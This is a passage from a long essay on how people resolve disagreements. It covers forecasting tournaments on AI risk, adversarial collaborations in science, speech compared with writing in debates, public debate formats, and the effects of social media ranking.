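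Yudkowsky took part in another series of exchanges in 2021, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others, about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. They typed to each other in a chat channel, mostly in live sessions, with gaps for reflecting and writing summaries. The exchanges clarified where they differed but did not bring them to agreement. In the same series, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, argued about how gradually AI would improve and had trouble finding any near-term event on which their predictions differed much.

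They eventually recorded different probabilities that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky's was higher, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is some evidence for his view, and we have it only because they wrote their estimates down. But neither had said the event was likely, and one result can't settle a dispute about the whole course of AI.

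LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, added a feature called Dialogues in 2023. Two or more people write replies to each other inside a single post, and can edit the text before publishing it. Dialogues have no winner. Readers can follow how people reasoned, but they can't count how often anyone changed their mind, because participants don't have to record their positions at the start and end.

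In 2018 and 2019, Scott Alexander ran contests on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, with prizes for the best adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree produce a joint study or text on terms they agree in advance. Pairs of readers on opposite sides of a question, such as whether childhood vaccination should be compulsory, spent months reviewing the evidence and then wrote one essay that both would sign. The pairs who finished reached joint conclusions, often cautious ones, but many others gave up.

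### Four months of forecasting

In those cases, nobody systematically measured what people believed before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, did so in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers designed the tournament's four stages to reward both accurate predictions and explanations that improved other people's predictions.

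*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months the explanations had not materially changed either side's views. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were perfect Bayesians. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who start from different priors could also agree about next year and disagree about 2100.

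In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander suggested a simpler reason: many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions might not have been enough to absorb them. One participant also recalled that teams wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that already had answers. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four measures. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk, so we can't tell from the scores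 which group should have moved toward the other's estimate for 2100.

The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts can therefore improve predictions even when the forecasters have failed to persuade each other. Taking a median also works when people have never communicated, so this isn't evidence that the four months of discussion helped.

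### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested Alexander's explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

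Participants could claim hourly pay for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and they tried to summarise each other's views.

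| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
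| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians on the main question shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six cited political or public reactions to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments had begun to talk about regulation. Only one cited something like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part, so it is impossible to tell how much of the convergence came from the exchange.

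Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups noted, for instance, that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The exercise resembles an easier version of an ideological Turing test, since the researchers compared the lists themselves and did not ask members of each group to identify which arguments came from opponents. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point moderate.

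The project also shows how much pruning a long exchange needs. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, all events that people could observe by 2030. The researchers picked 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and then four for forecasts of about an hour.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

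The reason is partly arithmetical. In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a concerned person at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens she will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will rise to 29.7%. These figures must average out to her present belief:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She could be greatly reassured, but she will probably end up slightly more worried. People usually don't expect the events that would transform their views.

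In CFAR's example of school uniforms, one claim settles the disagreement for both people. The project found no such claim. The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' beliefs depended more on progress in AI safety research, while the sceptics' depended more on the development of lethal technologies and on demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Resolving one group's uncertainty would often not have persuaded the other.

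The exchange did narrow what the two groups disagreed about. Both expected very capable AI by 2100, and they gave similar probabilities for severe harm over a thousand years. They differed mainly about how soon that harm would come, and about whether to trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning over the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A sceptic and a concerned participant who began by arguing over whether AI was dangerous could end by arguing over those two points, which would be progress even though their estimates hardly changed.

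### Scientists who test their disagreements together

Scientists who disagree can often run an experiment to find out who is right, unlike forecasters arguing about 2100. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual published attack, reply and rejoinder. The opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would favour whom. A neutral colleague often acts as arbiter and helps settle disputes.

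*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and none thought it was worse. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances.

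No respondent said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. It is hard to see how all the respondents could be right, since a study that favours one theory over its rival goes against the rival's supporters. Perhaps the losers didn't answer the survey, or both sides read a mixed result as support. Isch and colleagues also heard only from people whose projects were published or close to publication, so their figures probably overstate the method's success.

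The collaborations could improve knowledge even when nobody changed sides. One team found that its choice of analysis had partly caused the conflict with the opposing model. An arbiter said both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand. In *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) studied 6,181 Americans to test rival claims about which political groups are slowest to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. Their conclusion, that the answer depends on the question, may be closer to the truth than what either side would have published alone.

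In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*, after years of joint planning. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system affect one another, and expect to find its basis mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that frontal areas play a central part in this. The two sides and neutral researchers wrote down in advance what each theory predicted. Laboratories with no stake in either theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters.

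Some of each theory's predictions succeeded, but others did not. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was in view, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but it was mostly absent.

Neither side gave up its theory. In comments on the results, supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the relevant areas, while workspace theorists questioned whether the disappearance of an image was a fair test. The argument grew fiercer outside the project, where more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience after the first results appeared in 2023.

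*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a different adversarial collaboration on consciousness, suggests that agreeing on a test beforehand may not prevent such excuses when the theories explain different things. The collaborators then have to find experiments for which every theory makes a prediction. These predictions may be peripheral to a theory or need extra assumptions, and the theory's supporters may not be very confident in them. If a prediction fails, a scientist can give up only an assumption and keep the theory.

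### A joint statement about the future of AI

Two groups of writers on AI signed a joint text without settling their main dispute. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. That same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Members of the two groups debated three times, and the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

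That July, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a draft based on his conversations with the others, who rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

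Some of these points required little concession from either side. All the signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They define it roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that it would not be normal because they don't expect it to arrive so soon. The signatories also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, a minimum that both views easily meet.

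The signatories also make stronger commitments, saying that AI systems should not control critical systems, that developers should have to be open about their safety measures, and that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. A legislator could act on these points without deciding which group is right about the next twenty years. Both groups also agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 signatories, whose median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, accept this "only barely".

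The statement makes it easier to see where the two groups still disagree. They differ over how far high scores on AI tests translate into useful work, and over whether automating AI research would cause a surge in progress or run into other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data. They planned to work together on measurements that would show which future was coming. But they had already discovered at the workshop that their short-term predictions overlapped, so the writing mostly recorded that agreement. The predictions could still be wrong even though both groups share them.

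### Temple's claim against this record

These cases seem to count against Temple. The participants in the AI risk project had eight weeks, moderators and instructions to look for cruxes, and their medians still ended about 20 points apart. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for several weeks and ended roughly where they began.

However, the organisers of the AI risk project chose people because they disagreed deeply, and the best-known written debates are between people who had already disagreed for a long time. Suppose 100 pairs of people disagree about something. Seventy settle it in an afternoon, twenty after a week of letters, and ten never settle it. A researcher who recruited only from the last ten would conclude that letters don't work, although letters settled two thirds of the disputes that remained after the afternoon.

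The project also differed from the kind of debate Temple has in mind, in which two people trace a single contradiction to its cause. Nobody can yet check what AI will have done by 2100, and the forecasters could respond to a good objection by slightly adjusting a forecast instead of answering it.

Even a short written exchange can change minds when one side has evidence that the other lacks. In one experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it in writing with an AI system, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. After conversations lasting only minutes, their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on that experiment and reports that the effect also appears when people think the AI system is human.

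This suggests that the passing of days does not itself change people's minds. The AI system could produce the relevant facts at once, whereas most human debaters would need time to find them. If the days are useful mainly for research, Temple's format should help most when neither person has read the other's sources, and least between experts who have read each other's work for years.

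## Speech compared with writing

Other people share Temple's preference for arguing in writing. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) asked 202 online workers to imagine debating a stranger who strongly disagreed with them on a political issue. About 84% would have chosen to type, 9% to talk with video and 7% to talk without video. On average, they expected typing to cause less conflict than talking and to produce at least as much understanding.

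In the same paper, Bevis and colleagues report experiments in which people held such conversations, and the results went the other way. The experiments involved 1,576 people who talked or typed and 1,432 observers. (The paper also gives a total of 1,842 conversations, but this seems to count each conversation once for each person in it. The laboratory experiments had 743 pairs, and the main analysis of the campus events covered 179 conversations.)

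### Minutes of talking and minutes of typing

In the first experiment, the researchers paired 292 people at the University of California, Berkeley, who held strong, opposing views on a question such as whether the university should use racial quotas in admissions. Some pairs spoke on Skype with video, some spoke without it, and some typed. Everyone had two minutes to prepare. Each person then had up to three minutes to explain a position, and the pair discussed it for three more minutes.

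Afterwards, the participants rated how well they and their partner had understood each other, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.95 for people who spoke without video, 4.79 for those who used video and 4.30 for those who typed. Average ratings of conflict, on the same scale, were low in all three groups, at 1.51, 1.41 and 1.93 respectively. Adding video to speech made little difference to either rating.

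Three more laboratory experiments each varied the medium and one other feature. In one, some pairs went back and forth for six minutes, while in others each person delivered a single statement, face to face or by email. In another, the conversation lasted either six or twelve minutes. In the last, pairs either conversed freely or took separate, timed turns. The researchers also ran events on three American campuses with BridgeUSA, a student organisation that hosts political discussions. People sat across a table from each other with laptops in front of them and either talked or typed.

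The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for speech than for writing, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Understanding | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, voice or text | 292 | +0.48 | −0.41 |
| One statement each, or back and forth | 370 | +0.53 | +0.05 |
| Six minutes or twelve | 410 | +0.29 | −0.11 |
| Free conversation, or separate turns | 414 | +0.33 | −0.44 |
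| Campus events, pairs who disagreed | 52 conversations | +1.00 | −0.47 |
| All of these combined | | +0.45 | −0.23 |

The result for understanding is consistent, but the result for conflict is weaker because two of the experiments found no detectable difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means a randomly chosen speaker would report more understanding than a randomly chosen writer about 62% of the time.

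Speakers also enjoyed the conversation more than writers did, liked their partners more and thought them more competent. Speakers' opinions moved further towards their partners' than writers' did, but the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a random speaker would move further than a random writer about 54% of the time.

People who feel understood may be wrong, so the researchers added a check at Arizona State University, where the topic was the wall on the border with Mexico. After each conversation, participants guessed their partner's position on a seven-point scale. Speakers' guesses were 0.58 points closer to the truth than writers' guesses, even though the writers had twelve minutes and the speakers only six. This is the paper's best evidence for speech, because the researchers could check whether the guesses were right. But it comes from one evening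 with 34 people, and many of the pairs agreed from the start.

Across the campus events, speech also improved understanding between people who agreed, by 0.47 standard deviations. Talking may therefore help people understand each other on any subject, rather than helping especially when they disagree.

### The distance from a slow exchange

Temple could accept all these results and still prefer letters. Bevis and colleagues came closest to his format in the experiment with separate turns, which they call "asynchronous". One person had a minute to write or record a message, and the other had a minute to read or hear it. They then swapped roles, and went through this cycle three times. The whole exchange took twelve minutes, whereas even a medium exchange lasts three days by Temple's count. Each person had three minutes to compose, enough to write about 120 words at forty words a minute. Nobody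 could sleep on a reply or read a source, and there was hardly time to correct a sentence.

The single statements sent by email look more like a pair of short essays on the same question than an exchange. The writers had nearly five minutes, but they wrote before seeing the other side's view and never got to answer it.

The researchers found no sign that taking separate turns changed the advantage of speech, but they warn that their experiments were too small to settle this. Separate turns could plausibly have changed the gap in understanding between speech and writing by anywhere from −0.74 to +0.25, a range about three times as wide as the gap itself. The experiments could have reliably detected only a change of 1.25 or more. The researchers treat the variations as evidence that speech has an advantage in several kinds of short conversation, but caution against concluding that timing and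 length make no difference.

Typing is also slow. Spoken transcripts averaged 616 words and written ones 190. When Bevis and colleagues adjusted for the number of words, the gap in understanding remained, at 0.35, which suggests speakers didn't feel better understood just because they had said more. But we can't learn from any such adjustment what the writers would have produced with an evening to write and access to a library.

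The larger gap in the evidence is that it does not show whether the participants moved closer to the truth. They discussed matters such as the drinking age and reparations for slavery, for which nobody has correct answers to check against, and moving towards a partner's opinion does not necessarily mean moving towards the right answer. Suppose the right answer to some question is +2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and Ines is at +2 while Tom is at −2. If each moves half a point towards the other, Tom's error falls from 4 to 3.5 and Ines's rises from 0 to 0.5, so their combined error stays at 4. Both of them get closer to the truth only if it lies between their positions.

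The 84% may not have been making a mistake, either. They also expected talking to be more awkward and take more effort, and someone who wants to avoid awkwardness can sensibly type even if it leads to less understanding. They were online workers with an average age of about 41, imagining a debate after the pandemic, whereas most of those who had the conversations were students and had them before it. Bevis and colleagues acknowledge these differences.

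### Words and voices

Speech could help because people choose different words when they speak, or because a voice conveys something the words do not. To separate these explanations, the researchers presented the single statements from the laboratory to 971 online workers. Some heard the original speech, while others read a transcript of it. Some read the original emails, while others heard research assistants read them aloud.

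Both explanations were partly right. Even when the exchanges were read, pairs who had spoken seemed to understand each other better than pairs who had written, by 0.41 standard deviations. Hearing the speech instead of reading it added another 0.28 and made the pair seem less in conflict. Hearing someone else read an email aloud made no detectable difference, so a voice seems to help when it belongs to the person whose thoughts it expresses.

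Bevis and colleagues ran 699 transcripts through a program that scores "conversational receptiveness", meaning language that signals openness to the other person's view. The program adds points for phrases such as "I get that", "in my opinion" and "maybe". It subtracts points for negative emotion, for words such as "not" and "never", and for words that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "therefore". Speakers scored higher than writers, mainly because they marked their claims as opinions and expressed agreement more often, and used less negative language. But their higher scores explained only about a tenth of the advantage of speech in understanding.

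Avoiding "because" is a poor rule for debate, though it makes sense to deduct for the word when measuring how a remark comes across, since a string of justifications can sound defensive. Hüning and colleagues found that opponents' reasons were more strongly associated with people changing their votes on rent control than opponents' bare opinions were. A debater who cut her reasons to sound receptive would leave out what her opponent most needed to hear.

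The softer phrases may still be worth using. Receptive language was associated with a greater sense of being understood in both speech and writing, but the association was more than twice as strong in writing. A writer has time to add "I can see why the first report convinced you" before explaining what was wrong with the report. However, people chose their own wording, so pairs who were getting on well for other reasons may have written more warmly as a result.

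In earlier research, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, tested how hearing someone's words instead of reading them affects people's impressions of the speaker. They filmed six people explaining their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. They then gave each of 297 other people a video, a sound recording or a transcript of one of these speeches, with most of the "um"s removed from the transcripts. These participants rated the speaker from −3 to +3, compared with the average person, on traits such as being rational, sophisticated or warm.

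Among people who disagreed with the speaker, listeners gave an average rating of 0.63 for traits related to thinking, and readers gave 0.06. For traits related to feeling, the averages were 0.71 and 0.27. Adding a picture to the sound raised the ratings only slightly. People who agreed with the speaker showed no such pattern, perhaps because they assumed that anyone who shared their opinion had a mind like theirs. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that changes in pitch and pace let a listener hear someone thinking. For example, a pause before an answer may suggest that the speaker is weighing it.

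Hearing an opponent should help at the start of a debate. Someone who thinks his opponent is a fool has little reason to consider her argument, and hearing her may correct that impression. But the listeners judged the speakers more rational than the readers did, even though both groups had the same arguments. If a planning committee hears a developer in person and reads the residents' objections on paper, the developer may seem more thoughtful only because the committee heard him speak.

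Writing also loses tone. In 2005, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues, including Epley, studied how well people could convey sarcasm and other tones by email and by voice. The senders expected to be understood about equally well either way. Listeners mostly understood the intended tone, but email readers often misread it. The likely reason is that a sender hears the tone in her head as she types "nice graph" and forgets that the reader can't. Editing may not fix this, because she will hear the same tone when she rereads the message the next morning, so it is safer to state her meaning explicitly.

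There is little evidence that seeing and hearing a speaker makes it easier to catch a lie. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truths only slightly better than chance. People who could see a speaker but not hear him did worse than those who could hear him. In the 1990s, the psychologist Richard Wiseman had the British broadcaster Robin Day give two interviews about his favourite film, one of them false. Members of the public watched the interviews on television, heard them on the radio or read them in a newspaper, then voted on which was the lie. Radio listeners did best, followed by newspaper readers, while television viewers did little better than chance. The experiment tested only one liar, who was a practised performer.

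Lies are probably not the main source of false claims in debates. The tournament debaters that Schwardmann and colleagues studied came to believe factual claims that suited the side they were randomly assigned. Someone who believes a wrong figure will sound honest when stating it, so catching the error requires looking the figure up, which is easier in a written exchange.

### Following the promising lines

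Another argument for speech is that it lets people concentrate on the points they disagree about. A writer doesn't know what her reader will doubt, so she has to support every point in reasonable depth, and then support the supporting points. In a conversation, the speakers drop whatever they agree on and pursue the rest in depth until both are satisfied.

For example, suppose a woman has four reasons for wanting a bypass around her village. Each reason rests on three facts, and each fact takes a hundred words to explain, so a letter covering everything would run to 1,200 words. If her neighbour doubts only the reason about traffic, she could find that out in conversation with one question and explain that reason in 300 words.

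Someone might reply that writing produces fewer but better words, because people hold back their weaker thoughts. Defenders of the chess comparison think this misses their complaint, which is that writers address the wrong points. Both claims could be true. Letters can also focus on the right points if the writer first asks which of her reasons the reader doubts and waits for the answer.

Speech can go wrong in the way a chess program does when it misjudges a position and ignores the winning move. Two people who share an assumption will not examine it. If two neighbours both trust the council's estimate of a cost, neither will question it. Someone writing a letter on the same subject might notice, on reaching the paragraph about costs, that the estimate has no source. Conversation probably also favours points that people can settle from memory. A question that needs an afternoon in the archives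 looks unpromising to two people in a café, even if the conclusion depends on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, both experienced debaters, tried a quick way of choosing what to discuss in a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records the debate. Irving is chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution and previously worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky opened by saying that they would try to resolve all their disagreements within the hour, which made the audience laugh. He then suggested that they take turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, with the listener holding his hand higher the more he disagreed.

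Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much more capable than people to act as people intend. He expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could solve it. Irving raised a hand to signal strong disagreement. They discussed how Resolution hoped to make a difference, then examined in depth scalable oversight, the attempt to let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system.

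The hand signals suit speech. Each one takes a second and needs no justification, so two people can compare a dozen beliefs before they commit to arguing about any of them. Doing the same by letter would require each side to write a list and wait for answers, and people tend to add explanations when they write lists.

But hand heights show how far apart two people are, and a wide gap need not be a crux. The largest disagreement is often about a conclusion, such as how hard superalignment is, and may depend on many smaller ones. Scalable oversight seems more like a crux, since a reliable way to check powerful AI systems would presumably make superalignment look easier. Debaters could also repeat the hand signals at the end, which would take a minute or two and show which gaps had narrowed.

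The transcript also gives an idea of how much work it takes to turn speech into a permanent text. gustaf put the recording through five transcription services, merged the results with an AI model and then spent about six hours correcting them. He added links, and bracketed notes where a debater had shown disagreement without speaking, which a plain transcript would have left out. The debaters had no such text to consult while they argued.

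Speech therefore seems better for finding out what a disagreement is about, and writing for then checking the evidence. Debaters can use both, as the AI risk forecasters and the Rootclaim debaters did. Researchers could easily test an hour's conversation followed by a week of letters against either alone, and the test would be cheaper than most of the experiments described so far.

### Speaking before an audience

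Unlike the pairs in the laboratory, public debaters have to think about an audience, and some people refuse to take part for that reason. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, October 2026) describes what happened after Alexander challenged Pinker, a psychologist, to a public debate. Podcasters and debating societies competed to host it before Pinker had accepted. Pinker replied with an open letter instead, saying that debates in person seemed confrontational and not truth-seeking. He gave his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous and invited Alexander to answer them.

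Alexander agreed with Pinker about debates in person, but said that he had not proposed one to find the truth. He thought Pinker's writing on AI had been dishonourable, and joked that he had proposed a debate because Californian law prevented him from proposing a duel. He then repeated the accusation in a written reply. Writing evidently doesn't make an exchange friendly by itself, and an open letter has an audience just as a live debate does.

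Audiences can also have formal power over who speaks. In *will ai actually destroy humanity*, Liron Shapira presents a session from the LessOnline conference in June 2026 that copied *Surrounded*, an online series in which one person debates a crowd. Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, made a series of claims, such as that "godlike" AI is coming soon. Anyone could line up to challenge him, each topic lasted fifteen minutes, and audience members could raise flags to vote for a new challenger. This spares everyone a long speech from a weak opponent. However, CFAR would advise a challenger to start by asking what "godlike" means, and one who spends her first three minutes doing so may lose her place to someone livelier.

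In Oxford-style debates, the audience decides who wins. Intelligence Squared, which stages them in the United States, has traditionally polled its audience before and after, and given victory to the side whose share grew more. Suppose 60% support a motion at the start, 20% oppose it and 20% are undecided, and at the end 66% support it, 32% oppose it and 2% are undecided. The opponents win by 12 points to 6, though about two thirds of the audience support the motion. Counting the change is fairer than counting only the final votes, because it doesn't reward a side for being popular already. But it gives the less popular side more room to grow, and it lets people exaggerate their side's gain by voting "undecided" at first.

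In 2016, Justine Zhang and colleagues analysed transcripts of these debates. They identified words characteristic of each side's opening statements and tracked who used them in the discussion that followed. Winning teams tended to take up their opponents' points more, while losing teams were more likely to keep promoting their own. This is encouraging, because replying to the other side is what distinguishes a debate from a pair of speeches. But the researchers did not assign strategies, so the study cannot show that taking up opponents' points helped teams win. Teams with the stronger case may simply find it easier to do. A team can also take up a point in order to twist it.

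Televised election debates have far larger audiences but seem to persuade fewer of them. Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons studied 56 such debates in several countries, using surveys that asked people how they meant to vote before an election and how they had voted afterwards. They found that people interviewed just after a debate were no more likely to stick to their stated choice than people interviewed just before it, which suggests that the debates didn't help viewers make up their minds. Many voters did settle on a candidate during the last two months of the campaign, so they were still open to persuasion.

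Le Pennec and Pons's results are hard to compare with the Oxford-style results. People who buy a ticket to hear one motion argued at length are probably more willing to change their minds than people who watch two candidates cover a dozen subjects. An Intelligence Squared audience also votes while the closing speeches are still fresh, whereas Le Pennec and Pons looked at how people voted on election day, after the candidates' supporters, the newspapers and the viewers' own families had had time to respond. Some of the change that a live audience reports at the end of an evening might not last a week.

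## Argument on social media

Suppose the two gardeners who argued by email about weedkiller and bees had argued on X instead. They could still quote each other exactly and wait a day before answering, but most of their messages would be a few dozen words long. Strangers would applaud the sharper remarks, and the platform would choose which remarks to show to whom. A stranger might answer on behalf of one of them, and either gardener could stop replying without explanation. Any of these differences could make the argument go worse than it did by email.

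### Short messages

Twitter's original limit of 140 characters left room for about 23 words, at about six characters a word including the space. That is enough to say that scientists have shown a weedkiller kills bees, but hardly enough to add the dose and how they measured the deaths. The company doubled the limit in November 2017. Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019), in *Brevity is the soul of Twitter*, used the change to study the effect of length. They had a program classify 358,242 replies to American politicians, posted between January 2017 and March 2018.

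After Twitter doubled the maximum length of tweets, replies were less abusive, more polite and more constructive. People more often gave reasons for their opinions and checked facts. Good Authority's *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length* suggests that the extra space encouraged people to think about what they wanted to say. But the replies also showed less empathy and less respect for other people's views, and civility rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean*.

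Every user's limit changed at about the same time, so the researchers had no similar group of users who kept the old one for comparison. The news may have contributed to the difference. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) traced the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year to political events offline. Even 280 characters hold only about 47 words, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people wrote a page.

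### Playing to the onlookers

In Cardiff University's *What we've got here is failure to communicate* (2017), the philosopher Mark Alfano writes that debaters usually try to rally their own supporters, win over the unaffiliated, obstruct their opponent, demoralise the other side's supporters and manage the moderator. They can do all of this without using evidence to establish anything. Alfano thinks debate produces knowledge only if it is well structured and enough people follow the rules.

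On social media, onlookers can reward each message separately and everyone can see the like counts, whereas an Oxford-style audience votes once, after hearing both sides. Motte found that politicians' toxic tweets received about 17% more likes than their other tweets. The average tweet in the study had 750 likes, so the difference is roughly 130 likes. Motte adjusted for whether a tweet criticised someone and how strongly, which suggests that the extra likes are associated with the insulting style and not just with the criticism.

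A like doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and many of the people who liked the insults probably agreed with the politician already. A debater who wants likes therefore has little reason to address her opponent's doubts. If one of the gardeners admits by email that the study she cited used too high a dose, she moves the argument forward. If she posted the same admission on X, her supporters might wish she had kept quiet, and her opponent's supporters might circulate it as proof that she was wrong about everything.

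### Ranking by engagement

Most large platforms use a program to choose which posts each person sees first, largely by predicting which ones that person will click on, like or answer. An onlooker may therefore see a striking accusation without the careful reply to it.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a feed ranked by X's algorithm or to one that showed the latest posts first. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became about 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional media.

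Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views, probably because people who discover conservative activists through the ranked feed keep following them after they leave it. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the ranking off, found no political effects.

Neither switch affected affective polarization, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Two other experiments shifted these ratings by changing how posts were ranked. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people who installed a browser extension that could reorder their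 X feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or opposition to working with it. These made up about a tenth of what people saw.

After a week of seeing far fewer hostile posts, people rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them rated it 2.5 points colder. While scrolling, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry by about 5 points out of 100, and those who saw more felt angrier by about the same amount. When participants looked back on the week afterwards, there was no detectable difference in emotions.

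*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. On average, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they rated their own party lower. Two of the rankings had a detectable effect individually. One moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down, and the other added news from a politically balanced set of reliable sources.

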